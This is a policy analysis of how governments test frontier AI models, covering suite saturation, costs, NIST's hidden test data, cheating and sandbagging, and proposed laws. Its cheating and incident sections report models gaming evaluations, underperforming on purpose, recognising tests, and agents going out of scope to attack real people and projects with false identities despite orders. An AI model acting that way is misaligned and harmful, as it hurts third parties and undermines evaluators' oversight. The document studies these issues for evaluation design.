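The longest task would have to take an expert 35 hours if the doubling time is eight months, and about 609 hours, or 15 working weeks, if it is four months. Timing a single expert on the 609-hour task would cost roughly $107,000 at the Institute for Progress's rate for technical staff and take more than a third of the building time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a discussion of METR's suite, adds that most work of more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained, which makes it hard to turn into a test. It also mentions cheaper options, such as having AI judges estimate a task's difficulty, but many of these would not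 give results in human hours.

The formula assumes that progress continues at a steady pace, and it greatly overestimated how long AISI's own suite would last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a horizon of 16 minutes, and the suite's longest task was 12 hours. According to the formula, the horizon would take almost 44 months to reach 12 hours at AISI's November doubling time, or 26 months at its February one. About eight months later, Mythos Preview was solving the longest tasks every time. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest hacking model at the time, but that could explain only part of the gap. Forecasters who followed the field closely also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a software horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

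The formula also assumes that each doubling is equally hard for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The example above starts at two hours, where the assumption holds reasonably well. A test suite built when models could manage only three-minute tasks would have gone out of date faster than the formula predicts.

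Errors in the human times also affect the estimate of a test's useful life. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% whatever the method, but that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the times were wrong by the same factor, the error would cancel out of H/h, but evaluators often have to guess the times for the longest tasks. If H alone were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the useful life with a four-month doubling time would change by almost five months in either direction, which is more than the three months of use.

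The most generous assumption is that a suite works well until the horizon reaches the length of the suite's longest task. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain at 12 hours. If a suite becomes unreliable when the horizon reaches half the length of its longest task, it loses one doubling. With a four-month doubling time, that cuts its useful life from 12 months to eight, and a suite that takes nine months to build would never be reliable for the leading models.

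The starting horizon also depends on the token limit. With a higher limit, AISI estimated a 14-hour horizon, which would leave the 16-hour suite less than a month before saturation. The formula covers only saturation, but a leak could also make a suite unusable at any time.

### Could a test last for many years?

The Institute for Progress, by contrast, assumed in its estimate of CAISI's staffing that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who built them for other work. It wrote this after the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it knew how fast AI models' hacking ability was improving.

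IFP's assumption looks wrong for tests that rank the leading models. AISI's narrow suite and METR's enlarged suite both reached their limits in 2026, METR's within weeks. The assumption is easier to defend for a test that only has to show whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

OpenAI's safety policy contains such a line. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't mention any particular test or the scores of other models. If such an attack is dangerous, it remains so however many models can carry it out.

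Zero Energy comes fairly close to the second part of that definition, since AISI hardened the network and gave the models only an objective. GPT-5.6 Sol was on one side of the line and both Astra models on the other. A law could use that result even though the range can no longer be used to rank the models that solve it. High scores would also make the decision more secure. If a duty applied to models with a true success rate of at least 50%, a model with a rate of exactly 50% would have only a 0.02% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

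For a fixed line, the formula gives the date by which the test must be ready. If the line is at 16 hours and models can now manage two hours, the first model should cross it in about 12 months. A team that needs nine months to build the test would finish three months early, and the test would remain useful for every later model that might or might not have crossed the line. AISI used older hacking tasks in this way to compare open-weight and closed models, when the leading models had nearly saturated those tasks.

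A suite can also cover several lines at once. The security company Irregular divides its FrontierCyber test into four levels. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, but none of the Elite. The Elite level leaves room to measure better models, while the lower levels can still measure weaker ones. Setting the levels is difficult, though. Tasks that the designers considered harder were not harder for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 14% on Easy, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard.

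Some of the work IFP gives CAISI is also less exposed to saturation. CAISI would check foreign models for Chinese government propaganda and for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Questions about propaganda don't become useless when models get better at hacking. But IFP calls testing for backdoors an open research problem, so early versions of those tests would probably need replacing too.

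Even a fixed threshold needs to be reviewed over several years. Companies repair software and improve their defences, so a model that could break into a typical network in 2026 might be fairly harmless against one in 2029. The old test would then trigger duties for models that no longer warranted them. Attackers' tools improve as well, which can make a model dangerous at a lower score. If every leading model has crossed the threshold, the government will also need a new test to find out which are capable of something worse.

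### Does biology age more slowly?

IFP's assumption is most likely to hold in biology, because the subject changes slowly. Nobody can change the chemistry that a laboratory uses to recover a virus, so a well-designed laboratory task from 2024 could still represent the same danger in 2030. By contrast, a test based on a software flaw no longer represents a real danger once the company fixes the flaw, which can happen overnight.

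Written tests in biology haven't lasted well. By early 2024, models had overtaken human experts on the AI Security Institute's questions. The institute's researchers also test whether models can solve problems that come up during experiments. Models had more room to improve on chemistry questions in October 2026, when the best one scored about 67% on Scale AI's DualChem.

Studies of people working in a laboratory may stay informative the longest. They compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, so they have no fixed maximum score, unlike a list of questions. But they are too slow and expensive for a government to repeat for every model release.

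New technology can also change the biological threat. In October 2026 AISI reported on whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding such a tool from the public offers less protection. A biology test written in 2023 might have missed this danger even if it had stayed secret and difficult.

### What each view costs in upkeep

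An evaluator who wants to measure the leading models at all times has to keep building new tests. In the example with a four-month doubling time, each suite takes nine months to build and lasts for three, so the evaluator would have to start a new one every three months and would always have three under construction. With a doubling time of eight months, it would start one every 15 months, and a single team could manage with time to spare.

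The earlier estimate for writing 100 hacking tasks was two working years and $700,000. On that basis:

| | Doubling time of 4 months | Doubling time of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| New suites per year | 4 | 0.8 |
| Task writers needed, on average | 8 | 1.6 |
| Cost per year | $2.8 million | $560,000 |

At the faster pace, hacking tasks alone would take 28% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. The cost would grow, since the longest tasks would have to become eight times longer every year to stay ahead of the models. AISI could afford this more easily, but it would still need enough specialists to build the tasks.

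A fixed line would require fewer new tests but more maintenance. Staff would have to replace leaked tasks, update the software in the ranges, try new elicitation methods, and check that the line still corresponded to a real danger. Replacement tasks must be as hard as the old ones, or the legal threshold will move without anyone deciding to move it. Evaluators can check this by running both sets on the same models. Open-weight models suit this because an evaluator can keep copies indefinitely, while companies eventually withdraw closed ones.

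IFP's budget could cover this maintenance if CAISI kept much of the team that builds the tests, but moving nearly all the engineers to other work after the first wave of tests would be a mistake. The evidence better supports keeping a small permanent team for each field and setting aside money for a new test suite when models approach the next threshold.

### NIST's hidden test data

Secrecy matters more the longer a test has to last. In July 2026, CAISI's parent body, NIST, launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a platform that addresses this part of the problem. It tests models in an isolated computing environment on data their developers have never seen. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that the data is not intended for training and that participation is voluntary.

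Outside organisations can contribute data or models. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can access and a useful task to perform on it, and receives careful measurements of how well leading models perform it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and scoring. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores by name, with a measure of uncertainty.

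The arrangement could give the government a steady supply of new test data. A hospital or police force may hold data that has never been online and that it would never put in a public test. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and datasets, which would make it easier to retire a dataset after a leak. It also hopes to protect them well enough to accept sensitive but unclassified government information.

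So far the platform is small and has little to do with dangerous capabilities. It opened with three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. Its first phase will accept very few additional tests and models, and NIST has set no dates for later phases.

Hiding the test data also doesn't prevent saturation, because a model can reach the maximum score on questions it has never seen. Unless NIST limited the number of attempts, a developer could still learn a little about the data by submitting many versions of a model and comparing their scores. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows, so a regulator with 30 days to decide whether a duty applied would need guaranteed priority.

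## What happens to a result when a model cheats or a test has to be stopped?

A test can be secret, up to date and well funded and still give the wrong score because of what the model does during the test. A model may reach the goal by a route the designers did not intend, which evaluators call cheating. If nobody notices, the score is too high and may trigger a duty wrongly. A model may also perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging, so that a duty that should apply is not triggered. A model that recognises the test could use that knowledge to cheat or to sandbag, so the score could be wrong in either direction.

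### Cheating in AISI's hacking tests

On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for a published solution or attacking a computer that is not the target. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

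GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

To get these rates, AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and mark any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases they had found by hand. It may still miss some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds. Staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result AISI publishes, and as far as AISI knows, no cheating has gone undetected in those results. Asking the model is much less reliable, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

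AISI published the rates but not the scores before and after correction. The rates do limit how far a score could move. Suppose a model makes 475 attempts, cheats in 67 of them, and succeeds in 204 of the other 408:

| Treatment of the 67 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 204 / 475 | 43% |
| Leave them out | 204 / 408 | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 271 / 475 | 57% |

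A duty that applied at 50% would not cover this model under the first rule but would under the other two. Adding tasks would reduce chance error near the threshold but would not narrow this 14-point gap.

Counting all cheating as failure could hide a real danger in a hacking test. Looking up the answer reveals nothing about a model's hacking ability, but breaking into the computer running the test reveals quite a lot, and a real attacker would not care that the computer was out of scope. A legal rule would have to treat these cases differently and name someone to decide the doubtful ones. Developers could dispute those decisions, since AISI's models sometimes described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task.

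A rule triggered by a single success is especially vulnerable to cheating. If a model attempts to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in ten runs is 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or 74%. Someone would have to check the successful run for cheating before the duty could apply.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had already prevented METR from getting a measurement it considered robust for GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR began measuring the model's time horizon on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, METR (2026) reported. METR's standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, according to R&D World. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to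 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the interval is so wide because METR had to discard data from some of its most informative tasks.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, changing the scoring rule can shift the result by as much as 18 months of progress would. A legal duty triggered by a 16-hour horizon would exempt the model under METR's usual rule but cover it under either alternative. Better access might not have helped, because OpenAI had already supplied the model's raw reasoning and a version it called "railfree".

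### Can models tell a test from real use?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and agent work into tests and real use. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors.

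This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked to, but not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they act differently as a result. Evaluators also can't correct for recognition by simply subtracting an amount from a model's score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring recognition in open models and found that the measures were barely correlated, so a model that looks unaware by one measure may look quite aware by another.

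Knowing it is being tested probably does little by itself to distort a model's hacking score. A capture-the-flag challenge is plainly an exercise, and a model that still tries its best gets a fair result. But if the model holds back, its score will understate its ability. Suppose it can solve 55% of the tasks but deliberately fails one in five of those. It scores 44%, and a legal duty triggered at 50% does not apply.

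Sandbagging is also harder to check for than cheating, because a reviewer can inspect a success that a model got by cheating, while a deliberate failure may look like any other failure. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise testing ten ways to detect sandbagging. Until one works reliably on new models, sandbagging is one more reason to trust a score below the threshold less than a score above it.

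### The July incident

A week after AISI published its cheating study, it had to stop a test. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, describes the test, which compared a new cyber range with an existing one using seven models and 122 runs. AISI found that in ten runs, agents had gone beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

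In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, both common practice in such tests. The agents had not escaped from their isolated machines. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its scope, but Mythos 5 also went out of scope in runs where it had the information it needed.

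The incident would have damaged the measurement even if it had affected nobody outside. One agent left public messages and reusable material for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were no longer independent attempts, so the usual margin of error would be too small. The faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible, so a score from runs that used them would measure how a model handles such a task rather than how well it hacks.

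### Nine weeks without the riskiest tests

AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs. It also paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had made three changes. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, about nine weeks after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes:

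- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of tests while they run
- a reassessment of how AISI designs its tests and the environments they run in

The pause is mixed evidence about AISI's capacity. AISI found the problem through its own monitoring, told the public within days and repaired its systems faster than many organisations would have. However, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The repairs also required several of its teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

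The pause lasted nine weeks, most of the time that AISI estimated in July it takes for the length of hacking task models can complete to double. Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models in that time. The 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for testing would have run out twice. AISI continued some work, testing OpenAI's Astra model in early September and publishing a simulated test of its behaviour later that month. But one faulty test was enough to suspend the category of work that a hacking trigger would depend on. CAISI, with less than a third of AISI's staff, would presumably have found a similar repair harder.

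### What should the law say in the meantime?

If a duty applies only after an official test, a pause in testing exempts every model released during it, which gives a developer with a dangerous model an incentive to release it before testing resumes. If the duty instead applies to every untested model, companies bear the burden of the evaluator's mistake, and a government could hold up a product by failing to test it. Extending the testing deadline is fairer for a week or two, but a nine-week extension amounts to a ban.

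If AISI has to stop a test, the natural answer is for another institute to take over. The institutes in the International Network, listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), already share guidance and some software. A substitute would also need AISI's private tasks, staff who understood them and access to the model, which it could lose at the same time as AISI. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for roughly a month after its own models had breached live systems, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), which cites Reuters. For most of August, another institute could not have run those tests even if it had the tasks and the staff.

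The rule could instead rely temporarily on older evidence and treat a new model as covered if its predecessor was. This is reasonable for small updates, but it fails for the first models to cross the capability threshold, which matter most. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have been exempt because its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not solve AISI's Zero Energy range.

OpenAI's own "critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability would have caught it. A workable rule might therefore impose provisional safeguards when either the previous model's official result or the developer's own result for the new model is over the threshold, and end them after a fixed period unless an official test confirms they are needed. This rule would still miss a developer that tested its own model carelessly, but that temporary gap is better than exempting everyone or stopping every release.

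### Taking away the internet

AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it and because agents needed to download tools. Without it, a capable model may fail because it lacks a common program, and its score will be too low. But internet access also lets models search for published solutions, which inflates their scores. Removing access prevents this but makes the test less realistic.

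The safety gain is large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. At that rate, 100 attempts on that range would include about 21 such runs. The rate would probably be lower with correct instructions, but a legal duty would require the government to run tests like this on every leading model.

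Clear instructions don't always stop a model from breaking the rules. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the incident in a simulation where the model's summary of its earlier work included an explicit order not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they had answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's answers to predict whether it will follow the rules.

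A fully simulated internet would protect outsiders but make the test easier for the model to recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues dropped GPT-6 Astra from part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it considered that it might be under test.

AISI chose a middle course, with detailed network controls and internet access only when staff can justify it. This seems right for a legal test, because evaluators can adjust for the effect of restricted access on scores but could not make up for harming a member of the public. They can supply common tools on the isolated network, then estimate how much the restrictions still lower scores by running an older, weaker model with and without wider access. If the restrictions lower scores by a known amount,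 the threshold can be lowered too.

A smaller problem with live monitoring is that the score falls if the monitor stops a run by mistake and the evaluator counts it as a failure. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score about 52% if the monitor wrongly stopped one run in 20. The evaluator would need to repeat those runs.

### Who reads the transcripts?

All of these checks depend on someone reading what the model did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run of an AI research task that produced almost 13 million tokens. The main agent used tools 554 times and handed work to 79 other agents, which generated 89% of the text. *Transect* warns that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts.

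The earlier example of a basic hacking test, with 1,000 attempts, gives an idea of the work. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed, an automated monitor flags 12.6% of all attempts, successes and failures alike, and a reviewer needs half an hour for each transcript. At the Institute for Progress's rate for technical staff, the review would cost:

| What staff read | Transcripts | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
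| Every attempt | 1,000 | 500 | $84,000 |
| All successes, flagged failures and a tenth of the other failures | 449 | 225 | $38,000 |
| Flagged attempts only | 126 | 63 | $11,000 |

The middle option is probably the minimum a legal test could accept, because it includes checking every success that counts towards the threshold and looking for sandbagging among the failures. It costs nearly four times as much as the $10,000 of tokens for the test itself. Half an hour may be far too little time to review a long attack. If each run on a cyber range took a full day to review, one person would need 20 weeks for 100 runs, and finishing within 30 days would take about five people.

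Investigating something unexpected costs more. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. At the Institute for Progress's rate, their 18 person-days of staff time would cost about $24,000.

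Software can reduce how much evaluators have to read. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes how the non-profit Transluce used its own tool to find out why one OpenAI coding model scored 11.4 points below an older one. In under an hour, the tool identified timeouts as the probable cause. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model scored seven points higher. Without that check, an evaluator might have ranked the two models in the wrong order, even though no cheating was involved.

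Automated readers make mistakes too. Pilditch and colleagues note that several can agree and still be wrong, and that running the same analysis twice may produce different labels. Their tool, Transect, records which model made each judgement and links the judgement to the relevant passage in the transcript. In a legal dispute, a reviewer could then use the transcript itself, rather than the software's label, to defend the decision to count a run as cheating.

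## Which changes would make government tests more dependable?

Most American proposals would give CAISI more money and a permanent place in law, while the British debate is mainly about access to models. Politicians have paid less attention to how the tests are designed, although better design would cost little and much of it needs no new law.

### Permanent status and more money for CAISI

No law requires CAISI to exist, so an administration could close it or change its job without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It then had to pass the full House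 and the Senate. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. According to Transformer, House rules also kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An extra $10 million a year would pay for about 28 technical staff at the Institute for Progress's rate. That is a lot for a team of a few dozen, but the total would still be less than the $26 million that the institute estimates even a limited centre would need.

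Obernolte also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which two senators from each party introduced in February 2026, went to the Senate commerce committee. It would address the same shortage by expanding the authority to hire such experts, and would set up a programme of testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing. Sharing testbeds between agencies could spare CAISI some of the cost of building its own. Easier hiring would help less if good candidates still doubted that anyone would publish or act on their findings.

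None of this would let CAISI demand a model. S. 3952 has it assess systems using public or "voluntarily provided" information. U.S. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would forbid any government body to regulate a company using information the company had shared with CAISI. This would encourage companies to share, but it would also seem to rule out a legal trigger based on a model the developer had supplied. The bill would help protect CAISI from political pressure by giving staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity. It would authorise only $10 million, for 2027, and CAISI's legal basis would expire after six years.

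A permanent CAISI has better prospects in Washington than a duty on developers. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported that seven of the 26 House members who founded the caucus in November were Republicans, but that the White House remained firmly opposed to regulating AI. Transformer doubts that money alone would give CAISI enough authority. The AI Security and Innovation Act orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department could offer supercomputers and national security expertise, but its secretary could overrule the testers as easily as the Commerce secretary could.

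### Should developers pay for the tests?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has grown partly with money from the industry it regulates. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees, and in return the FDA has accepted target dates for its decisions. The fee for an application with clinical data now exceeds $4 million. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, found in 2002 that the fees had helped drug-review staff grow from about 1,300 to about 2,300. The median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months to 14. But the fees had helped the FDA less in keeping reviewers than in hiring them, since reviewers were leaving faster than comparable scientists elsewhere in government.

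A company pays the application fee whatever the FDA decides, so the fee does not reward approval. The target dates for decisions are a greater threat to the agency's judgement. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed their data. The industry also negotiates the target dates with the agency every five years, which gives companies some influence over how the FDA works.

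Similar fees could pay for AI testing. The Institute for Progress estimates $84 million for an equipped CAISI. If developers submitted 40 models a year, that would come to $2.1 million per model, about half the FDA's fee. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, gave a reason for asking more of the industry. She contrasted worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with £80 million for AISI (AISI itself reports £66 million). She did not propose a fee, but she asked developers to give more support to organisations defending critical infrastructure.

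The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. The FDA collects fees from many companies, whereas a handful of developers would pay most of an AI fee. If five paid equally and one left, income would fall by a fifth. Drug companies also run their own trials, which the FDA reviews over many months, while AISI and CAISI have to run the tests themselves within weeks. An AI fee would therefore need a guaranteed public contribution alongside it. American drug law has a similar requirement, since the FDA may collect its fees only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a minimum.

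### A legal duty to submit models

More money would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. In her December speech, Metreweli called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement for AI models, including open-weight ones, as it is for aircraft and medicines. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked in September for mandatory testing.

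In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models, defined risk thresholds and a power to stop a release. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company's safety assessment differs from the government's.

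On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty for developers to submit models. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds's colleague Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament in October that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government can hold both positions only while developers keep cooperating voluntarily.

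Some evidence supports Reynolds's fear. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article against regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. Even if the EU's stricter law caused the whole difference between the two, it affected about four releases in a hundred. But a company has less to lose by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, and a count of releases gives a minor update the same weight as a model that defenders urgently need.

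Britain may gain a narrower power anyway. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to prevent repeated AI security incidents, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith reads it much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests. On Smith's reading, a developer could fall under the law once an energy company or data centre used its model, so the government would often gain the power too late to test a model before release. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

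Parliament could put AISI on a statutory footing without making it a regulator. An act could protect its right to publish, fix its director's term and require developers to supply models, while another body decided whether a duty applied. This would fit the committee's view that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable. It would only partly reassure the officials, because companies would know that AISI's score could delay a product even if another body made the decision.

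### What resident bank examiners have achieved

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has examiners working inside the largest ones. They may inspect a bank's affairs without an invitation, a right METR's staff at Anthropic do not have. Fees from the banks fund the office, which sets its own salaries outside the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. A senior examiner who leaves must normally wait a year before working for a bank he or she examined, whereas AISI's parent department let its head of AI engineering join Anthropic the day after he left.

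Placing examiners inside banks has not made supervisors quick to find trouble or to act on it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, yet it missed the build-up of trades that cost the bank about $6 billion, partly because the bank left information out of its reports. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, who had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them. An AI law would need to specify what must happen after a finding, and by when.

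AI evaluators would also lack some of the examiners' advantages. Examiners check a bank's capital against a ratio that accountants know how to calculate, whereas AISI has to invent its measure and rebuild it as models improve. An American bank can't easily escape its supervisor, because it needs a charter and deposit insurance to do business. Resident evaluators with legal powers are therefore more realistic for the United States, where the developers are, than for Britain.

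### Accredited firms and licensed auditors

Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw the opposite conclusion from the September dispute. They want AISI to depend less on testing before release, because its access is no longer secure and other public bodies and American non-profits now compete with it. AISI would help build a British market in AI testing. It would define the abilities a firm needs to test models for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that had them. AISI would also do more research on verifying claims about AI systems, where it could serve as a neutral intermediary because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The government already has an £11 million fund for new testing technology, and in October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised further support for verification.

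This plan makes good use of Britain's position as a customer. A power company can make testing a condition of buying a model, which gives the developer a commercial reason to agree. The plan would suit duties on the use of AI in hospitals or power stations. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves credit AISI's early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and nobody can recall an open-weight model if it tests badly once it is released. AISI would also give up some of the work on unreleased models that attracts its staff.

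The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would use private auditors to ease the shortage of government testers. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the auditors. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft had not been introduced by July. Transformer reported that its limits on state AI laws went too far for most Democrats, leaving it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

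An auditor that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to report a score that delays the developer's product. CAISI could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their tests without warning. That takes staff who can recognise weak elicitation, so under licensing CAISI would have fewer tests to run but would need just as much skill.

### A cheap screen before the full test

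A two-stage trigger would save scarce staff time, whoever did the testing. Every model would first take a short, inexpensive screening test. Models scoring above a deliberately low cutoff would then take the full test, and only the full test could trigger the legal duty. Training-compute thresholds also filter models, but a screening test would measure what a model can do.

Suppose the duty applies to models that can solve at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks when experts get the best out of them. The screen has 100 independent tasks, with one attempt at each. AISI's experience with one model suggests that a quick set-up might score ten points too low, so a model exactly on the legal line would have a 40% chance of solving each task. Its standard error would be:

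√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The screen's cutoff has to be 32%, about 1.65 standard errors below 40%, to catch such a model about 95% of the time. A model that could reach 35% with full effort would score about 25% on the screen and would be sent on to the full test by chance about 7% of the time. A model that could reach 45% would be sent on about three times in four. Most of the unnecessary full tests would come from models like the second one.

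Now suppose that evaluators receive 40 models a year, of which four are truly over the legal line. The costs and error rates below are assumptions:

- The screen costs $20,000, for $1,000 of tokens and about three weeks of one person's time. It catches 95% of the dangerous models and sends on 25% of the others.
- The full test costs $500,000, for the $182,500 of tokens in the earlier estimate and about 11 months of staff time. It catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

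The screen would send on 3.8 dangerous models and nine others, on average. If c is the cost of the screen, C the cost of the full test and r the share of models sent on, then:

cost per model = c + r × C = $20,000 + 0.32 × $500,000 = $180,000

For 40 models, that comes to $7.2 million. The last column of the table shows a lower threshold, which catches 99% of the dangerous models but also sends on 60% of the others.

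| | Full test for every model | Screen catching 95% | Screen catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests per year | 40 | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| Cost per year | $20 million | $7.2 million | $13.6 million |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Other models wrongly covered | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

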